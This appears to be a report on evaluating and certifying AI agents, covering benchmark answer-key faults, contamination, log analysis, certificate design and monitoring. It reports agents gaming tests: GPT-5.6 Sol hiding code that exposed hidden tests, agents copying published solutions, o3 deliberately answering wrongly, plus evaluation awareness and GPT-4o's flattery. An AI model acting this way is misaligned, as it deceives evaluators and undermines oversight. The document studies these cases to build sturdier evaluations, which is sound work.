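τ-bench passes a customer-service agent if it leaves the database in the expected state, as Rabanser and colleagues describe. Sometimes the expected state is wrong. The researchers behind *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* checked all 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks. The two teams agreed that 20 were faulty and 21 were sound, which leaves nine on which they disagreed.

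When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is roughly what one would expect if agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row. The exclusion halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the average number passed all five times, which went from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25.

The higher figure may be too generous, because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. That helps find answer keys that reject correct work, but it misses those that accept bad work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks on every attempt, because the right outcome in many of them is to leave the database unchanged. That is well above the 20.8% that real agents averaged. A certifier can easily find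 this fault by running a do-nothing agent through its own benchmark. For the refund agent, a task with a dishonest customer should require a clear refusal as well as an unchanged account.

Other benchmarks contain similar mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 to get $708, but fails because the answer key requires the text "1628". *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) mentions tasks that asked an agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or the most tasks. No agent could do this, because the search tool returned at most five results and no other tool listed the staff.

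OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task, for example, described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

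OpenAI audited only the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and the rest may contain more. Three experts had already reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, so a certifier should not assume that one round of expert review is enough.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. A researcher assisted by AI agents judged 200 to be broken, and a group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that were too lax. Models had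 by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least about ten points of that score must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are lax or if it guesses or remembers the unstated details.

OpenAI did not publish scores on a repaired version of either benchmark, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, shows how repairs can affect scores. Strong models scored substantially higher on the repaired tasks than on the originals, because the faulty tasks had limited the score that any model could reach. The translation probably doesn't explain the rise, since scores on the unmodified tasks tended to be lower in Japanese. A separate repair made the benchmark count empty and malformed outputs as failures, and small models' scores fell substantially. Correcting a benchmark can therefore change how agents compare with each other,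 as well as their individual scores.

A certifier should budget for reviewing tasks by hand before the first official run. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 580 of its tasks this way and found that 101 needed correction. A person then attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed and confirmed that they could be solved. It would also be sensible to examine a sample of the tasks that every agent passes.

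### Leaked answers

A benchmark without errors is still a poor test if the agent's model was trained on the answers. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions end up in a model's training data. OpenAI looked for it by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini recited its description and the exact code change.

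GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the problem did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that option from the software's release notes. So contamination helps most where the tests are faulty, because a solver working only from the problem statement lacks the details they require.

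An agent with access to the web can also look up the answers during the test. The name of one SWE-bench Pro task included the identifier of the public change that solved it. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that downloaded the project's public history, searched for that change and copied the solution. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes other cases, in which agents that were supposed to research factual questions found the benchmark's dataset online and copied from it. A certifier can prevent this for the refund agent by testing it without access to the open web, which it does not need. An agent whose job is to search the web could not be tested this way.

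When an agent looks up an answer, the record of the run shows a trace of it, but when an agent recalls an answer from memory, the record can look just as it would if the agent had solved the problem honestly. Fresh or secret tasks protect against memorized answers better than any inspection of the run.

### One model with three time horizons

Some agents break the rules of the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

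METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this involved more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
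|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Under the first rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. Under the last rule, its horizon is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

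Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have, and either assumption may be wrong. Excluding cheating attempts biases the results if agents cheat mainly on tasks they find hard, because the remaining tasks are easier. Exclusion also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

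Suppose the refund agent makes 2,000 attempts. It passes 1,800 honestly, fails 100, and passes 100 by opening a file that contains the expected decisions. Its success rate is 90% if the laboratory counts the cheating attempts as failures, 94.7% if it leaves them out, and 95% if it counts them as successes. If the certificate requires 95%, the agent gets it only under the last rule.

METR's usual rule is the right one for this purpose. The shop has no file of expected decisions, so those 100 passes are no evidence about how the agent will handle its customers. Finding an unforeseen shortcut may still count as an ability for a regulator worried about what a model can do at its best. The certifier should write METR's rule into the plan before testing starts. It should also publish the number of cheating attempts next to the success rate, because an owner may not want an agent that tries to cheat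 to have access to her payment system, even if it passes.

The rule has to distinguish misconduct by the agent from carelessness by the laboratory. Shao and colleagues point out that reading a file or saving a result for later can spoil a measurement without breaking any rule. If nobody had told the refund agent to stay out of the folder, it would be unfair to say it cheated. The laboratory should discard the affected results, remove the file and run those tasks again for every agent it tested. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so agents should get identical instructions.

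Even the 90% could be too high, because it excludes only detected cheating. When Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs, the judge had caught 29 of the 38 that copied a solution. At the same miss rate, 100 detected cases would imply about 30 undetected ones among the refund agent's 1,800 apparently honest passes. The agent's honest success rate would then be about 88.5%.

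### Reading the logs

To find such cases, someone has to read the records of what the agent did. Log analysis is the systematic study of these records, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* explains how to do it.

The evaluator first decides what to look for, because this determines which of a reader's mistakes matter. In a search for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, false alarms do little harm because a person can check each one. In estimating how often something happens, both missed cases and false alarms distort the result.

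Next, the evaluator checks that the record is complete. It should contain everything the agent received, including its instructions, tools and settings, because a reader who has not seen the instructions cannot tell whether an action was permitted. It should also contain the model's reasoning where available, each action with its result, the final submission, and the grader's rule and verdict.

The evaluator reads some logs and turns a vague question such as "did the agent cheat?" into a written set of conditions, called a rubric. A language model can apply the rubric to thousands of logs, but people should label a separate sample so that the evaluator can measure how often the model is right. Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the scores. If shortcuts occur almost entirely in failed runs, they have barely inflated the success rate.

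To find the 25 faulty airline tasks, the researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the logs, the airline's policy and the answer key. Using a rubric, the models judged whether the agent had obeyed the policy and done what the customer wanted, and if so, whether a fault in the task explained its failure. The researchers then checked every task themselves. The table compares the other readers' findings with the researchers' final list.

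| Reader | Tasks flagged | Of these, on the researchers' list | Missed from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

The models missed very little, but each wrongly flagged about ten sound tasks, so they are useful for deciding what a person should read. The comparison may overstate their accuracy, because the researchers did their own check after the models' first one, which may have influenced them.

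In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the same logs show that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A shop that expected dishonest customers would have good reason to prefer Gemini.

Language models that judge transcripts can also be badly wrong, and running them twice may not reveal it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and had a language model judge from each transcript whether the agent had succeeded. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

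Im had two people label 120 of the conversations, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade. The judge passed at least ten of these, with or without the policy document. In one, the agent politely cancelled a reservation that it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation read like good service. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

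A simple rule with no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the rule would miss a refund of the wrong amount, because a change was expected and one occurred. The rule also works only if the certifier knows in advance what each task calls for, which is true in a laboratory but usually not in a shop. Still, the result suggests that a certifier should use ordinary software for whatever can be checked in the database and keep language models for narrower searches, such as looking for attempts to open the answer key.

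If models check the agents, someone must check the models. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* acknowledges that models make mistakes when reading logs, but argues that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible for the airline rubric, but Im's judge did poorly at a reading task that also sounds easy. So the certifier has to test how well each model detects the behaviour it is supposed to find. People should read a random sample of the logs the model cleared as well as those it flagged, because the flagged logs don't include the cases it missed.

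### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. There is some evidence that this recognition can change results. In 2025 tests that Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, took part in, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer wrongly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites both as individual instances, so they don't show how often a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how much this changes its score.

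In these examples the model underperformed on purpose. A shop would worry more about an agent that verifies every customer's identity during a test but skips some of those checks at work. Repeating the test cannot rule this out, because the agent could recognise every run as a test.

Searching the logs for remarks about being tested helps only while models write such thoughts down. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, because such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The absence of remarks about being tested is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the test was real work.

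A certifier can make its tests harder for agents to recognise by basing them on real complaints, with typing errors, irrelevant details and a believable order history. It must still keep the tests contained and separate from live systems, because agents under test reached real systems in 2026.

Deployment records allow a more direct check. Suppose the refund agent verified the customer's identity in 99% of test cases but only 93% of a shop's real ones. It might have behaved better because it recognised the test, or the shop's customers might have been harder to verify. The certifier could turn a sample of the shop's real requests into tests. If the agent again verifies 93%, the difference probably comes from the requests. If it returns to 99%, something about the test is changing its behaviour. This works best for conduct that the records show directly, such as looking up a customer before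 paying. Records of real requests don't include the correct decisions, so wrong ones are harder to find.

### Secret and published tests

Secret tasks are much harder to memorise or look up. The audit by Shao and colleagues offers some indirect support for using them. It confirmed a shortcut in only three of 981 runs on five internal test sets, far fewer than on most of the public benchmarks. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differed and the sample included some public runs because they looked suspicious. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

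However, keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are public, so a contributor to *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, could audit them independently. The contributor judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, but got no reply. Publication did not get the errors fixed, but it let other people learn about them. If the test were secret, a vendor could not prove that its refund agent had failed because the answer key was wrong, and a shop could not find out that a lax test had let a bad agent through.

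Secret tasks also become less secret with use, because the agent has to read them. If the agent's model runs on the developer's servers, those servers receive the text of the tasks. A certifier will need a supply of new tasks in any case.

A certifier could keep its current tasks secret, publish its method with a few examples, and release each set of tasks when it retires them. Independent reviewers could examine the current tasks, answer keys and logs in confidence, and a vendor who disputed a failure could ask them to review it. The retired tasks would still help detect leaks. If one vendor's agent does worse on the new tasks than on the published ones, and its score drops by far more than other agents' scores, it has probably learned the old answers. A drop across all agents may just mean that the new tasks are harder.

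## Turning results into a certificate and keeping it valid

Once the laboratory has removed the unearned passes, the certifier decides whether to certify the agent, using the rule it registered before testing started. It then has to specify which agent the certificate covers and when the certificate stops applying. This is harder for an agent than for a kettle, because a vendor can change an agent after selling it.

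### Averages, minimums and gates

The simplest rule is to pass any agent whose average is high enough, but an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose the refund agent gets 98% of ordinary requests right but only 70% of those with forged receipts. If forgeries make up 5% of the test, the agent averages 96.6% and passes a 95% requirement. Luck also matters near the threshold. With ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, an agent whose true rate is 94% would score 95% or higher more than one time in five. The certifier could require the whole margin of error to lie above 95%, but an agent would then have to score about 97%.

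A certifier could instead set a minimum for every measure, so the agent that falls for forgeries would fail. But a good agent could then fail through bad luck on any one measure. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of twelve minimums, and the results are independent, it has a 54% chance of meeting them all.

Levels with gates are a compromise in which most measures feed into a score, but a few can limit the agent's level whatever its score. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rate one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. It assesses how well the developers built the agent, not how often the agent succeeds, but a certifier could apply the same kind of rule to test results.

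Their method rates 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that goes on too long, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Each rating r earns credit according to the evidence for it, e, which is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code, 0.85 for the developer's own runs and 1 for the assessor's or another independent party's tests. Weights w of 1, 2 or 3 reflect how much harm a weakness could do:

> score = 100 × Σ w(r/3)e / Σ w

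Every 12.5 points earn one stripe. Nine of the 40 capabilities also belong to gates, six of them to two gates:

| Gate | Requirement | Result if the agent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | A documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, clear tool descriptions and protected passwords, each rated at least 1 | 0 stripes |
| Safety | Limited runs, reported failures, control over consequential actions, outside text kept apart from instructions, protected passwords and isolated code, each rated at least 2 | At most 1 stripe |
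| Demonstration | The safety behaviours shown in actual runs | At most 2 stripes |

An agent's final level is the level its score earns or the lowest limit set by a gate, whichever is lower. For example, a refund agent with a score of 60 would earn four stripes based on its score alone. But if its developers had done little to stop it from treating a customer's email as an instruction, a gate would limit it to one stripe, however good its documentation.

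The demonstration gate also depends on who ran the tests. The developer's own runs allow up to four stripes, and only tests independent of both the developer and the assessor allow seven. To show that it resists hidden instructions, an agent must handle at least 20 attacks it has not seen before, at least five times each, without a failure. Handling 20 different attacks without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

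### Evidence on the AgentStripes levels

Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public agents written in Python. They assigned levels by having language models judge the code and documentation without running the agents, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen agents got one stripe, and one got two. The level of the other twelve was undetermined because the judges lacked the files they needed.

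When a second panel of judges read the same files, it assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. In another comparison, both the panel and the selection of files changed, and the levels matched for only 11 of 22 agents, which is no better than chance. An agent's level could therefore depend on which files the assessor's software showed the judges.

The gates also mattered far more than the score. Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, credits and other scoring settings 2,000 times, and this never changed the final level of more than one agent. Lowering the safety gate's minimum from 2 to 1 changed the level of 13 agents. They chose that minimum by judgement, without outside experts. The judges also often disagreed about which agents fell short on two of the safety requirements: reporting failures and keeping outside text separate from instructions.

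The judges were all models from one family, and no people rated the agents for comparison. The researchers developed the method themselves and revised its rules after seeing results on the same 30 agents. They have not yet tested whether agents with more stripes do less harm, but they propose a study that would include attacking agents to see whether those held back by the safety gate break more rules. They write that a level is not a certification and advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment.

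Gates still suit the refund agent, because the shop would not accept double payments in exchange for better-written replies. A certifier could base the gates on test results, and might refuse a certificate if the agent can pay more than $100 by any route or obeys a hidden instruction in any of 300 varied attacks. It would consider the success rate only if the agent passed both gates. It would have to justify using 300 attacks by the failure rate the shop can tolerate.

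### What a certificate should contain

Naik and colleagues require every level to come with its range, the date, the versions of the method and judges, the strength of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a customer or an independent party. A certificate needs at least as much detail. For the refund agent, it might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The laboratory's name and its independence from the vendor |
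| Agent | Version 3.2, with a hash of its full description |
| Operating envelope | English requests about orders of up to $100, with the listed tools and permissions |
| Result | 95% of decisions correct, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and a separate figure for forged receipts |
| Violations | The number at each level of severity, and the number of cheating attempts |
| Tests | Benchmark version, 200 tasks, ten attempts at each, and the dates |
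| Decision rule | The minimums and gates, with a link to the plan registered beforehand |
| Evidence | A link to the full report, with its hash |
| Validity | The date of issue, the expiry date and the changes that end it sooner |
| Status | An address where software can check whether the certificate is suspended or revoked |
| Signature | The laboratory's digital signature over all of the above |

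A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so the shop can use the hash to check that its copy of the report is the one the laboratory signed.

### A signed credential

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes carrying benchmark scores in a signed credential. Whoever controls the agent registers an identifier for it on a blockchain and gives the agent a secret key for signing messages. An issuer then checks claims about the agent by sending test queries to its tools, running a benchmark, and looking for a watermark in the agent's text to confirm which model wrote it. The resulting credential names the agent by its identifier.

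The paper's example certificate reports a score of 0.785 out of 1 on version 0.2.1 of AgentBench, with a link to the full report and a hash of the dataset. The score is an unweighted average of four scores, so it doesn't show that they range from 0.68 for operating a computer to 0.89 for lateral thinking. The certificate gives the benchmark's version but not the agent's.

Suppose the refund agent presents such a credential to a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent sends it a random number, and the refund agent signs the number together with the credential. The supplier's agent checks this signature and the issuer's signature on the credential. It also checks that it trusts the issuer and that the credential belongs to the refund agent's identifier and has not expired. Because the number is new each time, an impostor cannot replay an old reply.

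This establishes that the issuer made the claim and that the agent now replying controls the right key. Whether the claim is true depends on the issuer, and Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly. If the vendor replaces the model but keeps the key, the signature will still be valid, even though the old model earned the score.

Xu and colleagues recognise that a credential cannot show an agent's current state, so they add a readiness probe. Just before the interaction, the other party asks the agent to do a small task with particular tools, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and calculating a hash, within a time limit. An agent that passes is online and can use those tools, but it might still make mistakes in its actual work, such as refunding the wrong people.

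### A certificate tied to the agent's tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when an agent's tools change. The issuer lists every tool with its version and a hash of its code, calculates one hash for the whole list, and puts that in the certificate. Whenever the agent requests access to something, the verifying software recalculates the hash from the agent's current tools. It grants access only if

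> hash of the current tools = hash in the certificate

and the certificate also passes checks on its signatures, its limits and whether anyone has revoked it. If someone gives the refund agent a tool for editing order records, the two hashes will differ and the agent will lose access until an authorised person approves the change.

A matching hash shows that the listed tools are the ones the issuer approved, not that they are safe or that the agent uses them well. The hash leaves out memory and conversations because they change constantly. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description. If a payment company raised the limit inside its own service from $100 to $1,000 without changing the tool's name, version or interface, the hash would stay the same.

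The model is harder still to check, because most agents use one on somebody else's servers. Zhou's certificate names the model, but the tool hash cannot show which model answered. Special hardware can attest to what ran, though Zhou notes that most hosted services don't offer it. The alternative is to replay recorded inputs through the declared model and compare the outputs. If n independent replays all match, then with 99% confidence the share of inputs on which the two models differ is at most

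> 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

The bound is 8.8% for 50 replays and 0.9% for 500. These bounds assume that the replayed inputs resemble the agent's real ones. A substitute that behaved differently only when a message contained a certain phrase would probably pass.

Replay also requires a model to give nearly the same output twice. In Zhou's tests of nine models, the average match between repeated outputs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou suggests accepting a match of at least 0.10 for prose but also reports an average match of 0.114 between models from different providers, so a typical substitute from another provider could pass that test. Zhou later combines four measures of similarity. For the refund agent, comparing only the decision and the amount would be simpler.

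Even a perfect match would not rule out a change by the model's provider. If the provider altered the model last week, yesterday's output and today's replay both come from the altered model. To detect the change, the certifier would need to keep inputs and outputs from the day it tested the agent, replay those inputs, and compare the new outputs with the old ones.

### Directories of agents

Other people also need somewhere to look up an agent and its certificate. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose a directory modelled on the system that turns web addresses into server locations. A registration authority checks an applicant's identity and details, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the agent's key to its name. The agent has to renew its registration periodically, and the authorities can revoke it, for example if someone steals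 the key.

A directory like this can tell the shop who runs an agent, but a listing is not evidence that the agent works well. Huang and colleagues give the example of a translation agent whose name includes its provider and version number and ends in "hipaa", the abbreviation for a US health privacy law. Providers can define that ending themselves, but a hospital could easily mistake it for a finding that the agent complies with the law.

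Some directories also test the agents they list. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes one that publishes an agent only after it passes an evaluation, and that automatically re-evaluates agents whose results are old. In the paper's demonstration, six agents answered five prompts each and all passed. Even five perfect answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Automation makes it easy to retest agents on time, but the test still needs enough prompts to detect the failures that matter.

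### Expiry, suspension and revocation

A certificate may need to expire even when nobody has changed the agent, because dishonest customers find new tricks, shops change what they sell, and researchers discover attacks that the original test left out. Naik and colleagues require a new assessment before anyone reuses a result more than twelve months old. *Delegation Rights* would let the standard change as information about weaknesses and abuse comes in, so an unchanged agent could pass one year and fail the next.

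*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would instead reduce an agent's certified robustness a little every day:

> effective robustness = certified robustness × e^(−λt)

where t is the time since certification and λ sets how fast the value falls. With λ at 0.1 per year, a score of 0.95 would count as 0.86 after a year. This encourages vendors to renew, but the lower figure is not a measurement of anything. The agent may be as good as ever, or a new kind of fraud may have made it much worse in a week. The same proposal includes audits at random times, which become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. These seem more useful, because a vendor cannot prepare for them and they produce new evidence.

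The certifier needs responses of different strengths for problems that arise before a certificate expires. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* outlines a four-step life cycle. The certifier issues the certificate, tests the agent again if monitoring shows unusual behaviour, suspends the certificate with a grace period if the problem persists, and revokes it immediately in an emergency. The paper presents the life cycle as a subject for research and acknowledges that it has no formal protocol yet.

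*Delegation Rights* suggests that a certifier can suspend a certificate before a full review when a risk is immediate and severe. When the facts are in dispute or the vendor can fix the fault, the vendor should get notice, time to fix it, an appeal and a new test. For example, if three shops report that the refund agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, the certifier should suspend the certificate that day. If the success rate appears to have fallen from 95% to 93%, the certifier can first check whether the fall is real.

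*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that revoking its access does not delete its history. A shop whose agent gave out bad refunds in May will want to know in July whether the agent's certificate was valid when it gave them.

Suspension protects a shop only if somebody notices it. Software that checks a certificate's status once a month may rely on a suspended certificate for weeks. Zhou's design checks at every request and refuses access automatically, which is safer, but a harmless update can then stop all refunds. It could also discourage vendors from fixing security holes, since a corrected tool has a new hash and no longer matches its certificate, while the faulty one still does. A certifier could avoid this by offering a quick review for security fixes and a short grace period before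 the full retest.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would require a new certificate whenever a change to the agent's technical specification or environment could alter how it interacts with people. It gives the example of a new tool that can modify a database, which creates new situations in which the agent might need to ask for approval. Applied literally, this rule would make a vendor repeat the whole process after many small corrections. It seems more practical to match the retest to the change:

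| Change | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer version | Full retest |
| Instructions | The vendor adds a rule about opened cosmetics | Test that rule and a random sample of everything else |
| Tools | The agent can now edit order records | Full retest for any new kind of action, otherwise a test of the affected tasks |
| Memory | The agent starts to remember earlier decisions | Full retest, then regular checks as its memory grows |
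| Environment | A courier redesigns its tracking page, or a new fraud becomes common | Test the new cases and look for them in deployment |

Testing a sample of "everything else" after the instructions change is a form of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because a new sentence about cosmetics could also affect how the agent interprets the rest of the policy.

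Some changes happen without any announcement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that when a tool's server changes the tool's description, the agent may gain new powers even if its developers release no new code. It also lists corrupted memory, leaked passwords, detected hidden instructions and unusual patterns of tool use as reasons to revoke an agent's access. A vendor cannot schedule retests for these events, so someone has to monitor for them.

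A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same, and the developer's own tests can miss the change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI explained in May that its offline evaluations and user trials had looked good and that it had no pre-release test for this kind of flattery.

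In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic acknowledged in a postmortem that September that its evaluations had missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Nobody had meant to change the model, so a rule requiring a retest after each new version would not have helped.

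Naik and colleagues let run-based ratings expire when the model service behind them changes. This is the right rule when somebody detects the change. Chan and colleagues add that claims about future behaviour may become outdated simply because an agent has been operating for a long time. A certificate for a refund agent that keeps no memory between customers avoids much of this problem.

### How many runs a renewal takes

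Suppose the vendor moves the refund agent to a new model, and the certifier wants to know whether its success rate has fallen from 95% to 90%. It decides to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (counting rises as well as falls), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent runs needed on each version is

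> n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 95% and 90% this gives about 435 runs on each version, or 870 in total. Smaller falls need many more:

| Fall in success rate | Runs on each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 140 |
| 95% to 90% | about 435 |
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 |
| 95% to 94% | about 8,200 |

The runs have to be independent, so the certifier needs 435 different tasks rather than ten attempts at each of 44. If writing and reviewing a task takes twenty minutes, a new set takes about 145 hours. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because a hard task is hard for both. But this works only if the old version is still available and the vendor hasn't seen the tasks.

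Even with 435 runs, the certifier will miss a five-point drop one time in five. It will also raise false alarms: if it tests a harmless update every month for a year, for example, there is about a 26% chance that at least one update will look significantly worse. After a bad result, the certifier should therefore run a second test with new tasks before revoking the certificate, and it should write this requirement into its rules in advance.

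An agent can also get worse gradually. If five updates each lower its score by one point, from 95% to 90% in total, a test that compares each version with the previous one will probably miss every drop. The certifier should compare each new version with the one it originally certified, or with the fixed requirement.

Models change quickly. The Princeton reliability study covered 15 models that three companies released in 26 months, about one every five months from each company, and it did not include every release. Vendors also update their scaffolds and instructions between releases. A certifier could retest at fixed intervals, as the AIUC-1 certification scheme does every quarter, and ask shops to stay on the certified version until the next test. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but a vendor cannot always keep an old model running on another company's servers.

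### Monitoring between tests

Continuous monitoring can cover some of the time between tests. It helps most where software can recognise a failure by itself. A program that compares payments with orders can catch every double payment as it happens, and one case is enough to start an investigation. Monitoring can also track how often the agent verifies a customer's identity, how much it refunds on average and how often employees overrule it.

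Wrong decisions are harder to monitor because someone has to work out the right one. If an employee at the shop reviews 100 randomly chosen requests a month, she will need more than four months to collect 435. Fifty shops that each reviewed ten requests a month could collect 500 in one month and send the results to the certifier. The shops would have to judge cases by the same standard. The certifier would also have to allow for differences between their customers and set-ups, because a fall in the overall share of correct decisions might mean only that a shop with many disputed requests had joined.

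The certifier can also send the agent a small, fixed set of test requests every day and compare its answers with the original ones. This would help detect sudden changes like the server faults in 2025. The requests must cover the behaviour that might change, though. OpenAI's tests in April 2025, for example, could not measure flattery. An agent or its vendor can also easily recognise a fixed set after a while, so the certifier should mix in new requests.

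Public signals such as downloads, ratings and complaints take almost no effort to collect and arrive all the time. They mostly measure how many people use an agent and how they feel about it. A cluster of complaints about missing refunds could justify testing again. But customers who receive money they are not owed will rarely complain, so the failures that cost the shop most may leave the ratings unchanged or even improve them.

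## Who issues certificates, and why their incentives matter

Strict testing rules protect the shop only if the certifier is willing to fail a vendor who pays its fees. A certifier that fails too many refund agents may lose business to a more lenient one. The shop owner, who would suffer most from a lax certificate, is usually not the certifier's customer.

AIUC-1 is the best-developed scheme for certifying individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025, and several companies now hold its certificates. The vendor pays for the certificate, and AIUC has several roles that other industries usually divide between separate organisations.

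### What AIUC-1 requires and tests

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reproduces the standard's requirements. There are 51 in six areas, not counting two that AIUC has retired. Six of the 51 require outside experts to test the agent's behaviour.

| Area | Requirements | What outside experts test |
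|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | – |
| Security | 10 | Resistance to attacks such as hidden instructions |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's scope, and other risks defined for the customer |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts, and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | – |
| Society | 2 | – |

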